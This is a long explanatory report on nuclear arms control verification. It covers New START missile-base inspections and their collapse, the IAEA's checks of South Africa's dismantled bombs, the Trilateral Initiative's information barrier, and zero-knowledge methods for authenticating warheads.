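### One inspection at a missile base

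Each side could carry out ten "Type One" inspections a year, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight "Type Two" inspections, at sites such as repair and storage depots for missiles that were not deployed. An American Type One inspection at a Russian missile base went roughly like this:

1. The United States gives at least 32 hours' notice that a team is coming, without naming the base. The team assembles at a staging post in Germany or Japan and flies to Russia.
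2. After landing, the team leader names the base. The base then has to stop moving missiles, so that nobody can rearrange them before the team arrives.
3. At the base, the Russian hosts declare how many re-entry vehicles are on each deployed missile there. A re-entry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere, and the treaty counts each one as a warhead.
4. The inspectors choose one missile, and the hosts expose its front end. The hosts may cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, but each needs its own cover, so that two cannot pass for one.
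5. The inspectors count the covered shapes, compare the total with the declaration and write down any discrepancy.
6. If the hosts say that some object is not nuclear, the inspectors can test it with a neutron detector. They measure the background level first and then the object.

Plutonium constantly gives off neutrons, so an object containing a plutonium warhead should produce a reading well above the background. The test would be much less reliable for a warhead made only of highly enriched uranium, which emits very few neutrons.

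The order of the third and fourth steps matters most. The hosts must declare how many warheads each missile carries before they know which one the inspectors will choose, so the inspectors can test all the declarations at the base by counting the warheads on one missile. Suppose Russia had 400 deployed missiles and had secretly put an extra warhead on 40 of them. If the inspectors chose ten missiles at random in a year, they would have a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, of finding at least one of the 40. Over two years the chance would rise to 88 per cent. If Russia had cheated on only four missiles, the chance would be about 10 per cent a year. (These figures are slightly too high, because some of the ten visits went to bomber bases.) The inspections were therefore likely to expose large-scale cheating but could easily miss a handful of extra warheads, which would make little difference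 between arsenals of this size.

In 2011 each country used its full allowance of 18 inspections, according to the US government's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By 1 February 2023 the official American totals were 328 inspections, 25,449 notifications and 19 meetings of the commission. The Russian state news agency TASS gave the same figures for inspections and meetings but 25,311 notifications. The difference of about half a per cent probably reflects different cut-off dates or ways of counting.

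### What the inspectors never saw

New START inspectors counted warheads without confirming that a covered cone contained one. This is not a serious weakness under a limit on deployed weapons, because a country that wants to cheat will hide real warheads and gains nothing by mounting fakes that count toward its limit. In verified dismantlement, however, a country could cheat by handing over a fake and keeping the real warhead. Inspectors would then need proof that an object is a warhead, and the New START detector could only help to show that an object was not one.

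The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missile but did not require either country to give up any warheads. Each side could remove the nuclear device and the guidance system before a missile went to the elimination site, where inspectors watched crews burn, crush or blow up the rest. The United States later rebuilt warheads from its Pershing II missiles as bombs for aircraft.

Under START I and New START, foreign inspectors had no right to count warheads in storage, which their owner could later put back on missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes that both countries have reserve warheads that they could load onto existing missiles and bombers. Even the count of deployed warheads was partly set by a rule, because each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry.

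Most shorter-range weapons were also outside the system, and Russia has many more of them than the United States. In 1991 and 1992 the two countries' presidents announced large withdrawals of such weapons, but these were parallel promises with no inspections. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations tried and failed to negotiate verifiable limits on shorter-range weapons. American officials have considered a single limit on all warheads, deployed or stored, short-range or long-range. Verifying it would require inspectors to enter warhead storage sites, which neither country has opened to the other for routine counting under a treaty.

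The United States and Russia have by far the most experience of inspecting each other, but they have never agreed on how to verify the dismantlement of warheads. They came closest in March 1997, when Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in Helsinki that a third START treaty should include measures to make warhead stocks transparent and to cover the destruction of warheads. Negotiations were supposed to begin once START II entered into force, but it never did. The 2002 Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own, and New START returned to counting deployed weapons.

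### How the inspections stopped

New START inspections stopped in March 2020, well before the treaty ended, when both governments suspended them because of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, the two governments began discussing how to resume inspections in mid-2021 but could not agree. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally barred inspectors from its sites and complained that its own teams could not get equal access to American sites. The U.S. State Department (2023) replied that the United States had been ready to receive Russian teams since June 2022 and that Russia had not asked to send one since February 2020.

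In November 2022 Russia postponed a meeting of the consultative commission, and in January 2023 the United States declared Russia in violation of the treaty. Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, and Russia gave formal notice a week later. Putin's conditions for returning were unrelated to how inspections worked. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that he wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and wanted Britain and France to join the arms control talks.

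Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February. The United States withheld its next data update in March and stopped most of its own notifications on 1 June. The two countries continued to warn each other of missile launches and large exercises under agreements from 1988 and 1989. Russia also promised to stay within New START's numerical limits.

The loss of inspections mattered most when Russia was near the treaty's limits, because satellites could still rule out large violations. In its 2025 *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, the U.S. State Department expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads in its last update, and the department thought Russia might have exceeded the limit of 1,550 by a small number during parts of the year. The department said that even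 full inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty.

New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two presidents used it in 2021. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to the limits for another year after the treaty expired. On 5 February 2026, the day it expired, Donald Trump wrote that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one. Six days later Russian officials said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

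Without the treaty's rules, its numerical limits lose their meaning. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the arms control researchers Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to stay within the limits for six months, and pointed out that it had no agreed definitions or verification. Lewis expected that American submarines might go back to sea with more warheads on their missiles. Russia would have no way to count the added warheads.

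### Talks in 2026

The United States and Russia were holding no formal arms control negotiations at the start of December 2026, and no such negotiations included China. In June the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the Americans had shown some interest in discussing strategic stability, but that a full dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman called talks long overdue. By 20 October Ryabkov saw no basis for them. Mironov (2026), in *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности*, quotes him as saying that the only contacts were occasional meetings between senior officials on the margins of UN gatherings and other conferences.

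On 19 November Xi Jinping hosted Putin and Trump in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three presidents. The last of the four points in their joint statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), is about nuclear weapons. The presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The statement contains nothing about reducing or inspecting arsenals, and preventing proliferation concerns other countries' weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the presidents gave no timetable for the dialogue, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

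The next day Ryabkov told reporters that the summit might become a starting point. But he saw no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

China's position may have shifted slightly. China has traditionally refused arms control with the two larger powers until they make deep cuts, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat this condition in Shenzhen. The omission is weak evidence of a change, because that same morning Trump told Fox News that when the Chinese were asked to stop building weapons, they asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 of its own. American and Chinese officials last met on nuclear arms control in November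 2023, and China declined a follow-up meeting because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Officials from the two countries met quietly on the sidelines of other gatherings in 2026, but those meetings were about American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

The United States, Russia and China disagree on who should negotiate. Since February the Trump administration has asked for talks that include both Russia and China. Two days before the summit, the Kremlin's spokesman said that arms control was a matter for Russia and the United States to discuss. China is reluctant because it has less motivation to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries', as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out.

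### Should the owners inspect each other?

The best argument for bilateral inspection is that the United States and Russia carried out hundreds of inspections on each other's territory while aiming missiles at each other. Reciprocity was a major reason this worked. Each side knew that its own team would soon ask for the same access, so it had a reason to treat visiting inspectors reasonably well. Each side also sent its own military experts and did not have to rely on an agency's findings.

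Two governments can also agree on a treaty quickly. American and Russian negotiators finished New START in about a year, whereas the multilateral Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade.

An international team could have counted the covered cones under New START without learning how to build a bomb, because the count reveals almost nothing about warhead design. The more relevant secrets were military, such as the layout and routines of missile bases, which neither side wanted to share with an agency that answers to many governments. Design secrecy is a much stronger objection when inspectors have to establish that an object is a warhead. The United States and Russia already know how to build advanced warheads, so an accidental glimpse would teach their inspectors relatively little. It could teach an inspector from a non-nuclear country a great deal, and Article I of the Non-Proliferation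 Treaty forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help others make nuclear weapons.

Other states are parties to Article VI and have an interest in whether the two largest arsenals are shrinking, but under this arrangement they received mostly published totals and had no right to check them. The Deep Cuts Commission's *After the New START treaty* suggests that other countries treat continued respect for the limits as a measure for Article VI. Without data or inspectors, they cannot apply that measure themselves. They can urge the United States and Russia to return to talks on a successor to New START, as the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) asked the ban treaty's members to do at their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026.

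Bilateral inspection also has no third party to settle disputes. The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid, but Russia went ahead with it. Similarly, the INF Treaty ended in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and their joint commission could not resolve the dispute. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should raise such disputes early and in confidence, before positions harden. This advice is sensible, but it might not have saved the INF Treaty, since American officials raised the suspect Russian missile privately in 2013, a year before they accused Russia in public.

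The model is also hard to extend to the other nuclear-armed states. Nine countries form 36 pairs, most of which have no treaty to build on. Equal limits made reciprocity simple for the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are similar in size. China would open a much smaller force to inspection, and it relies more on secrecy to protect that force from attack.

The inspections depended on the relationship they were supposed to steady. The pandemic interrupted them, and the collapse of relations over Ukraine then kept them from resuming, when each side had most reason to want them. An international agency would probably not have gained access either, because governments can turn away international inspectors too, and Iran has kept the IAEA from some of its facilities. But an agency would still have its staff, its records and a standing duty to report that it could not get in. The American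 and Russian inspectors worked for their own governments under a treaty that no longer exists, and neither side has inspected the other's missiles since March 2020.

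## The IAEA in South Africa and the Trilateral Initiative

The International Atomic Energy Agency has twice come close to becoming an inspectorate for nuclear disarmament. In 1993 it set out to confirm that South Africa had eliminated its nuclear weapons. From 1996 to 2002 it worked with the United States and Russia on a system for monitoring plutonium from their dismantled warheads. Both times it could act only because governments had asked it to.

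### A power that waits for a request

The IAEA's statute dates from the 1950s, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it mentions disarmament. Article III requires the agency to work in line with United Nations policies "furthering the establishment of safeguarded worldwide disarmament". The same article authorises it to apply safeguards "at the request of the parties, to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement", and to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asks. If Washington and Moscow agreed to dismantle 1,000 warheads each and wanted the IAEA to monitor the fissile material, the agency could do so without amending its statute.

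The disarmament clause governs how the agency carries out its existing functions and does not add a new one. The clause on requests covers disarmament, but the agency cannot invoke it on its own initiative. Chalmers (2015), in *The IAEA and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a guide from the London research group VERTIC, explains that a request must come from the parties to a disarmament agreement or from the UN Security Council. A ruling by the International Court of Justice is a third, more remote possibility. The Security Council made a request in 1991, after the Gulf War, and inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq that had not yet produced a bomb. The Council could not do the same to any of the five nuclear-weapon states, since each has a veto. Even after a request, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors must approve the verification agreement.

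The statute therefore gives the IAEA the power to verify disarmament but no duty to do so, and it does not oblige any state to ask. Waiting for requests also makes it hard to prepare, because the agency finds it difficult to justify hiring weapons experts and buying special equipment before a government has asked for the work. In 2014 the agency's members resolved that it "must remain ready to assist" with disarmament tasks, although its director general had acknowledged a year earlier that it was "lacking" in this area.

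### Six bombs, already dismantled

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and planned a seventh. In 1989 its government decided to end the programme. *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) describes how technicians melted down the highly enriched uranium cores, including the one for the seventh bomb. They wrecked the other key components so that nobody could reuse them, and destroyed documents on how to design and make the weapons.

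In 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state and signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It did not mention the six bombs it used to have, and the treaty did not require it to, because a new party must declare its nuclear material but not its past weapons. That year inspectors began checking the inventory of South Africa's large nuclear industry, which included its own enrichment plants. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs, and the government invited the IAEA to examine the former weapons programme.

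The agency now had two jobs under different authority. The safeguards agreement obliged South Africa to account for its uranium, but inspectors could visit the former bomb workshops and the test site only at the government's invitation. The government offered full access to any place connected with the programme and case-by-case access to others that the inspectors wanted to see.

With no bombs left to look at, the inspectors had to reconstruct the programme from several kinds of evidence:

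- **Production history.** They compared the operating records of the plant that had enriched the uranium with the material that had gone in and come out, to judge whether it could have made more bomb material than South Africa declared.
- **Paper records.** They examined the records of dismantlement, the transfer records for weapon components, and surviving documents on design and explosives research.
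- **People.** They interviewed staff who had taken part in the dismantling.
- **Sites and samples.** They visited military sites, saw surrogate weapon parts and the remains of destroyed components, and took environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear material long after the work has stopped.

Any one of these could mislead. A government can forge a dismantlement record, for example, but it is much harder to make the forgery agree with years of plant logs, with the samples and with what its own former employees told the inspectors.

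The inspectors also influenced how thoroughly South Africa disarmed. According to Mian and colleagues, they suggested further items to destroy and recommended that components be destroyed so completely that nobody could measure their critical dimensions or recognise what they were for, and that restoring one would take longer or cost more than designing a new one. Inspectors also watched crews fill in the shafts that South Africa had dug in the Kalahari desert for nuclear tests.

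The agency did this with very little weapons expertise of its own. Only one member of the team, an American, knew how nuclear weapons are made, according to Chalmers. Two Russians on loan from a weapons laboratory joined later.

### How sure the inspectors were

In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of any remaining sensitive components that had not been made useless or converted to peaceful or commercial use. The lead inspectors later wrote that their assessment was "not free from uncertainty". They had found "no indications to suggest that the initial inventory is incomplete", which is a weaker claim than that it was complete.

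The caution was justified, because the inspectors could confirm that the declared uranium was there and that it fitted the history they had pieced together, but they could not count the bombs. If South Africa had hidden the core of another bomb, the best clue would have been a shortfall in the uranium accounts. Estimates of what a closed plant produced years ago always have a margin of error, which can hide a small stock.

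The IAEA did not conclude until 2010, nineteen years after South Africa's first declaration, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, attributes some of the delay to verifying the dismantlement after the fact, which added "time to the clock". Some of the delay also arose because the IAEA draws this broader conclusion only for states with an Additional Protocol, and South Africa's did not enter into force until 2002.

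South Africa was also about as easy a case as inspectors are likely to get. The arsenal was tiny, and the government wanted to be believed. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) credits the outcome to the government's transparency and cooperation. Even so, when the programme ended, sixteen former weapons workers unexpectedly threatened to sell what they knew. They later admitted they were bluffing to get a better retirement package.

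Mian and colleagues say that repeating the exercise in the United States or Russia, which each built tens of thousands of warheads, could take decades and leave large uncertainties. They would rather have inspectors watch the dismantling. They also want nuclear-armed states to start keeping records now of each warhead's assembly, movements and dismantlement, in a form that inspectors could trust later. No agreement requires this, but it would cost much less than trying to reconstruct 70 years of production afterwards.

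### The Trilateral Initiative

South Africa melted down its bomb cores before the inspectors came, so they could weigh and sample the uranium without learning how to build a weapon. The United States and Russia wanted to admit inspectors at an earlier stage, while some of their surplus plutonium was still in the shape of weapon parts.

Russia, the United States and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative in September 1996. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative* (1997) names its founders as the Russian atomic energy minister Viktor Mikhailov, the American energy secretary Hazel O'Leary and the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix. The initiative was a feasibility study, so neither country promised to submit any particular amount of material. The three parties held 98 joint events over six years, according to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

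Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA office responsible for the Initiative, explains its main rule in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001). Each state would choose which plutonium or uranium to submit, but once it had done so, it could not withdraw the material and would have to accept inspections. This is much stricter than the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary-offer agreements, which allow withdrawals.

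Shea also describes how far such a system might go, in order of ambition:

1. Inspectors monitor material that the owner has already processed until nothing about it is secret.
2. They also monitor material that still has secret properties, including intact weapon parts.
3. They confirm that the items have the properties of weapon components.
4. They start when crews take the warheads off their missiles, and so can verify specific arms reductions.

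The Initiative covered the first two levels. Even complete success would have shown only that certain plutonium was staying out of weapons, not that any particular warhead no longer existed. The second level was worth including because converting weapon parts to unclassified forms is slow and expensive, and waiting for that could have delayed inspection by decades.

### A box with two lights

The parties considered every measurement method they could think of, starting with those the IAEA already used, and concluded that all of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore chose an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or no. According to Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* (2021), it would tell inspectors whether a closed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether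 there was more of it than a minimum agreed for that facility.

American and Russian laboratories built a prototype, a large box that showed a green light for yes or a red light for no and shut itself down if anyone opened it. They demonstrated it in 2009, seven years after the Initiative ended. The method worked only for plutonium, but many weapons also contain highly enriched uranium.

Getting both sides to trust the box was harder than designing it. The host country's security officials had to be sure that it leaked nothing, and the IAEA had to be sure that nobody had rigged it to show a green light. If the agency supplied the equipment, the host would examine it by undisclosed methods and might never return it. If the host supplied it, the agency would be relying on a machine made by the country it was inspecting. One proposal had the host build several identical copies, so that the IAEA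 could take one away to examine and seal the rest. In 2001 Shea still called this problem, known as authentication, the agency's most challenging task, and the parties had not solved it when the work stopped.

They also had to decide how much missing material would matter. Ordinary safeguards are meant to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb. For the Initiative, the working group planned its sampling around a loss of about one per cent of the monitored stock, although it never formally adopted that figure. One per cent of 34 tonnes of plutonium would be 340 kilograms, enough for about 40 bombs by the IAEA's usual figure of eight kilograms per bomb. That standard might be tolerable between countries with thousands of warheads, but it would be far too lax for verifying complete disarmament.

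### The agreement nobody signed

By late 2001 the model agreement, the legal text that each state would sign with the IAEA, was in its ninth draft. The agency had decided against adapting the voluntary-offer agreements. Those agreements assume that a state will declare the properties of its material and let inspectors take samples. Neither country could do that with weapon parts without breaking its own secrecy laws and Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rewriting the agreements would also have looked like a special favour to the nuclear-weapon states.

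Under the draft, monitoring of the material would continue indefinitely unless the owner used it up or diluted it until it was of no further nuclear use, or another IAEA verification arrangement took over. The parties also discussed letting a state swap its material for an equivalent amount. They never agreed on when plutonium was beyond recovery or on who would pay, although one unofficial estimate put the cost at only $10 million a year.

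In 2000 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty called on the United States, Russia and the IAEA to "complete and implement" the Initiative. In September 2001 the American and Russian ministers and Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as the IAEA's director general, committed to completing the agreement. When they met again on 16 September 2002, they concluded instead that the working group had fulfilled its task, according to the joint statement published by the Acronym Institute. The United States and Russia said their experts would promptly start discussing further three-way cooperation, but Mayhew reports that no meetings followed.

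Mayhew attributes the initiative's failure mainly to "bad luck on timing", because the new administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had other priorities. This explains when the initiative failed, but other problems probably contributed. The United States wanted both sides to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms, but it planned to submit whole plutonium pits, while Russia wanted to melt its plutonium into two-kilogram balls. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement and did not get it. Mayhew also points out that calling the project a feasibility study made it too easy to abandon. The governments could declare the study a success without placing any plutonium under inspection.

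No state with nuclear weapons has taken up the framework and finished the details, though *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament* (Rockwood and Shea, 2015) argues that any of them still could.

### Thirty-four tonnes each

The Initiative also lost attention to the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, which the United States and Russia signed in 2000. Unlike the Initiative, the agreement bound each country to dispose of a set quantity of weapons-grade plutonium, at least 34 tonnes. It also called for early consultations with the IAEA about verification, and Shea expected the Initiative's system to cover most of the plutonium.

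Estimates in 2001 put the cost of disposing of plutonium at $6.6 billion for the United States and about $2 billion for Russia, and the work was expected to take around 20 years. The countries could turn the plutonium into reactor fuel or mix it with highly radioactive waste. Russian experts thought the mixing would be too easy to reverse. The Americans considered the radiation a sufficient deterrent, especially since a government that wanted more bombs would have easier sources of plutonium.

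The agreement entered into force in July 2011, after the two sides amended it to rely on turning the plutonium into reactor fuel. The American fuel programme then drew heavy criticism at home, and the United States came to prefer diluting and burying the plutonium, but Russia objected. The IAEA had a small project in its budget to prepare inspection procedures and equipment, but by 2015 neither country had concluded verification arrangements with the agency, Chalmers reports. Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States, and signed a law withdrawing Russia from it in October 2025.

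The two countries completed their 1993 uranium deal without the IAEA. Russia earned money from the diluted uranium, whereas the plutonium had no buyer and would cost both governments billions. The IAEA's involvement did not cause the plutonium agreement to fail, but could not prevent the failure either.

### Whether the IAEA should have the task

The IAEA is the obvious candidate to verify nuclear disarmament. All the nuclear-armed states except North Korea belong to it. It has inspectors, laboratories and long experience with seals, cameras and confidential data, which a new body would have to build up. Chalmers notes that groups representing 124 states supported a disarmament role for the agency in papers for the 2015 review conference. The IAEA would do part of the work anyway, since ordinary safeguards can cover warhead material once it is no longer secret.

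The IAEA's members still disagree about whether it should have this role. Mayhew and colleagues describe a 2024 workshop where safeguards experts concluded that the agency would certainly have one, provided that it did not gain access to classified weapons information. That condition would be a major constraint on inspecting warheads.

One doubt about having the IAEA verify disarmament is that its board would have to rule on any suspected violation by a nuclear-armed state. No member can veto the board's decisions, but it reports violations to the Security Council, where the United States or Russia could block any response. The board would also still need the accused government's cooperation on other matters, such as Iran. Chalmers suggests that governments with nuclear weapons may be cautious too, because they worry about setting a precedent for later disarmament or prefer to deal with another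 state directly.

Money is a more practical obstacle. Member states generally hold the IAEA's regular budget to zero growth after inflation, so disarmament inspections would compete with existing work unless governments paid extra. If all members contributed, countries that had never built a bomb would help pay for inspecting those that had. If contributions were voluntary, inspections could stop whenever a donor lost interest. The sums are small by military standards, however. A 1997 US Department of Energy study, cited by Mayhew and colleagues, put the cost of a first inspection at the Pantex warhead plant at between $2.5 million and $12 million, with the higher figure including permanently stationed inspectors. Disarming states would also save at least some of what they spend on their arsenals.

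Staffing is harder to fix with money. Most of the agency's employees come from countries without nuclear weapons, and few know what a warhead workshop should look like. Those who do are mostly on loan from nuclear-armed states, and other governments may suspect them of putting their own country first. Chalmers adds that the IAEA moves most staff on after a few years, so even the borrowed experts soon leave. The South African team's weapons experts left long ago. Training permanent staff would solve that, but it would also spread sensitive knowledge among people from many countries, which safeguards exist partly to prevent.

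Taking on disarmament could harm the safeguards system in other ways. A quarrel with Russia over warheads might make Russia less helpful when inspectors needed support elsewhere. If the agency accepted a one per cent loss in Russia while pursuing a few kilograms in a non-nuclear-weapon state, that state could reasonably complain of a double standard. The difference makes technical sense while large arsenals remain, but an agency that depends on being seen as impartial would find it awkward to defend.

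Some of these problems are arguments for a separate body. SIPRI (2012) proposed one for a possible treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons, arguing that the IAEA's existing mandate and practices would hinder it in nuclear-armed states. Shea's book *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2019) goes further, proposing an International Nuclear Disarmament Agency while leaving some disarmament missions to the IAEA. This division seems sensible because the IAEA's experience is with nuclear material, and a specialist body could handle the warheads without exposing safeguards inspectors to weapons secrets.

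A new agency might not be easier to fund. Mayhew and colleagues observe that most UN bodies get no budget increase, even for inflation, which is a stricter rule than the IAEA's. They also expect that a disarmament department inside the IAEA would have to recruit its weapons experts from the disarming states, and a separate agency would face the same shortage. Other countries would then have to trust those experts, unless their own inspectors could check a warhead without learning how it was made.

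## The UK-Norway Initiative and the problem of secret warhead designs

Before inspectors watch a state dismantle a warhead, they have to confirm that it is real, which specialists call authentication. They could do this easily by opening it and weighing its contents, but no state will let them because warhead designs are secret.

The owner has both military and legal reasons to keep a warhead's design secret. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) mentions miniaturisation techniques and the ratio of explosive yield to mass as details that could help another state build or improve a weapon. An inspector from a non-nuclear country who learned too much could also put both governments in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the host's under Article I and the inspector's under Article II, which forbids seeking or receiving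 help to make nuclear weapons. Neither article mentions inspections, so this is an interpretation, but many experts share it, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026).

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) call it a paradox that inspectors must become confident that an object is genuine while learning nothing about it.

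### Attributes and templates

Researchers have developed two kinds of test. In an attribute test, the two sides agree on a few properties that a warhead should have, none of them secret in itself, and check the object for each one. The Trilateral Initiative's prototypes, for example, checked for plutonium, its grade and a minimum mass.

Gamma rays from the object can show whether it contains plutonium and whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, meaning that it is overwhelmingly the isotope plutonium-239. To work out the plutonium's mass, instruments count its neutrons, which come mostly from another isotope, plutonium-240. If the count corresponds to 240 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 6 per cent of the plutonium, the object contains about four kilograms of plutonium.

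Attribute tests are weak because the owner knows exactly what will pass. If the agreed minimum is two kilograms, the owner of a four-kilogram warhead core can take out nearly half the plutonium and still pass every check. A plain lump of plutonium would pass too. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston accept that governments have preferred attribute tests so far, partly because nobody has to bring a secret object to the inspection for comparison, but argue that deeper cuts will need something stricter.

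A template test compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides already accept as real. Instruments take a detailed radiation "fingerprint" of each, and the two should match. This can reveal missing plutonium and distinguish one type of warhead from another. But a fingerprint reveals far more about a warhead's design than measurements of a few attributes do, and if the reference is fake, copies of it will pass the test.

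The usual proposal is to let inspectors pick the reference warhead at random from those on deployed missiles, much as New START inspectors picked a missile after the hosts had declared what each one carried. A government that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to fill them with dummies. Inspectors would have to track the reference warhead for as long as they used it, and they would need one for each type of warhead.

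### From a gamma spectrum to a green light

Each isotope of plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies. A germanium detector measures the energy of each ray that hits it and builds a spectrum, a graph of how many rays arrived at each energy. The positions of the peaks identify the isotopes, and their relative heights indicate how much of each there is. The spectrum also gives clues about the layers around the plutonium, because they absorb some energies more than others.

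In 1989 the Soviet Union invited independent American scientists to the Black Sea to measure the gamma spectrum of one of its warheads. According to Fichtlscherer and colleagues, the resulting publications probably contain the most precise public knowledge of how a real nuclear weapon is built. States that own warheads therefore have good reason not to give inspectors a spectrum.

An information barrier hides the spectrum. Its electronics find the peaks for plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, calculate the ratio between the two isotopes and compare it with a threshold the parties agreed in advance. A green or red light shows the result, and the box then deletes the data.

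The threshold has to stay fixed, because an inspector who could change it and repeat the measurement could find the secret ratio by halving the range each time. Ten yes-or-no answers would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

The Trilateral Initiative had already shown how hard it is for both sides to trust such a box. Specialists call the host's check of the equipment certification and the inspectors' check authentication. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that certification also covers whether the equipment is safe to use near nuclear weapons.

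The box may still contain secrets after a measurement, so the host will not want inspectors to take it away for examination. Modern electronics make both checks harder. Kowitt and colleagues point out that a chip can contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

### Counting bubbles

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that avoids measuring the secret design. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In Scientific American's *Put Up Your Nukes*, Glaser called the approach "almost embarrassingly simple".

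The method uses neutrons and template matching. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to a set of detectors behind it, and the number that reach each detector depends on what is in the way. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays there to be counted, so the detector needs no electronics. The host can also put bubbles in the tube beforehand by exposing it to neutrons. An inspection would go like this:

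1. The two sides agree on a maximum count, which is roughly what a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
2. In private, the host works out how many bubbles a real warhead would produce in each detector, and preloads the detector with the rest.
3. The host brings two sets of preloaded detectors, which should be identical. The inspector decides which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test.
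4. The operators expose both objects to the beam, and the two sides count the bubbles.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, used a maximum of 1,000 in a computer simulation. The other numbers in this example are invented:

| Detector | Bubbles from a real warhead | Preload | Total, real warhead | Bubbles from a fake | Total, fake |
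|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 420 | 1,120 |
| B | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 |
| C | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 790 | 990 |

With a real warhead, every detector ends up with a count of about 1,000. The inspector knew that number before the test, so he or she learns nothing about the warhead from it. The counts vary at random by about 32 either way (the square root of 1,000). The preloads vary at random too, so the inspector learns nothing from the scatter either. With the fake, detectors B and C are within the usual scatter, but detector A exceeds 1,000 by nearly four times the usual scatter.

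A dishonest host might try to preload one set of detectors to match the fake, with 580 bubbles in detector A instead of 700. That works only if the inspector happens to use that set on the fake. If the inspector uses it on the real warhead, detector A will show 880. The host therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each round, and about a 97 per cent chance over five rounds. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the figure as 95 per cent.

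In the simulation, the researchers replaced the tungsten rings in a test object with lead rings of the same size. They set the test so that 5 per cent of genuine objects would fail and need retesting. With 60 to 65 detectors, the test passed the fake less than 1 per cent of the time.

A panel at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the method and found serious problems. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that a trusted reference warhead has to be present at every inspection. Without one, the test shows only that the objects are alike, and they could all be empty containers.

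The method also protects secrets only if everything works as intended. If the neutron source failed in the example above, the detectors would show their preloads of 700, 450 and 200, and anyone could subtract these from 1,000 to recover the measurements of the real warhead. Small positioning errors could leak information more slowly, over many inspections. Even showing that the equipment rejects a fake could reveal information, because any result other than 1,000 exposes part of the preload. The panel suggested shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that inspectors could not tell where a mismatch was, but it was not sure this would be enough.

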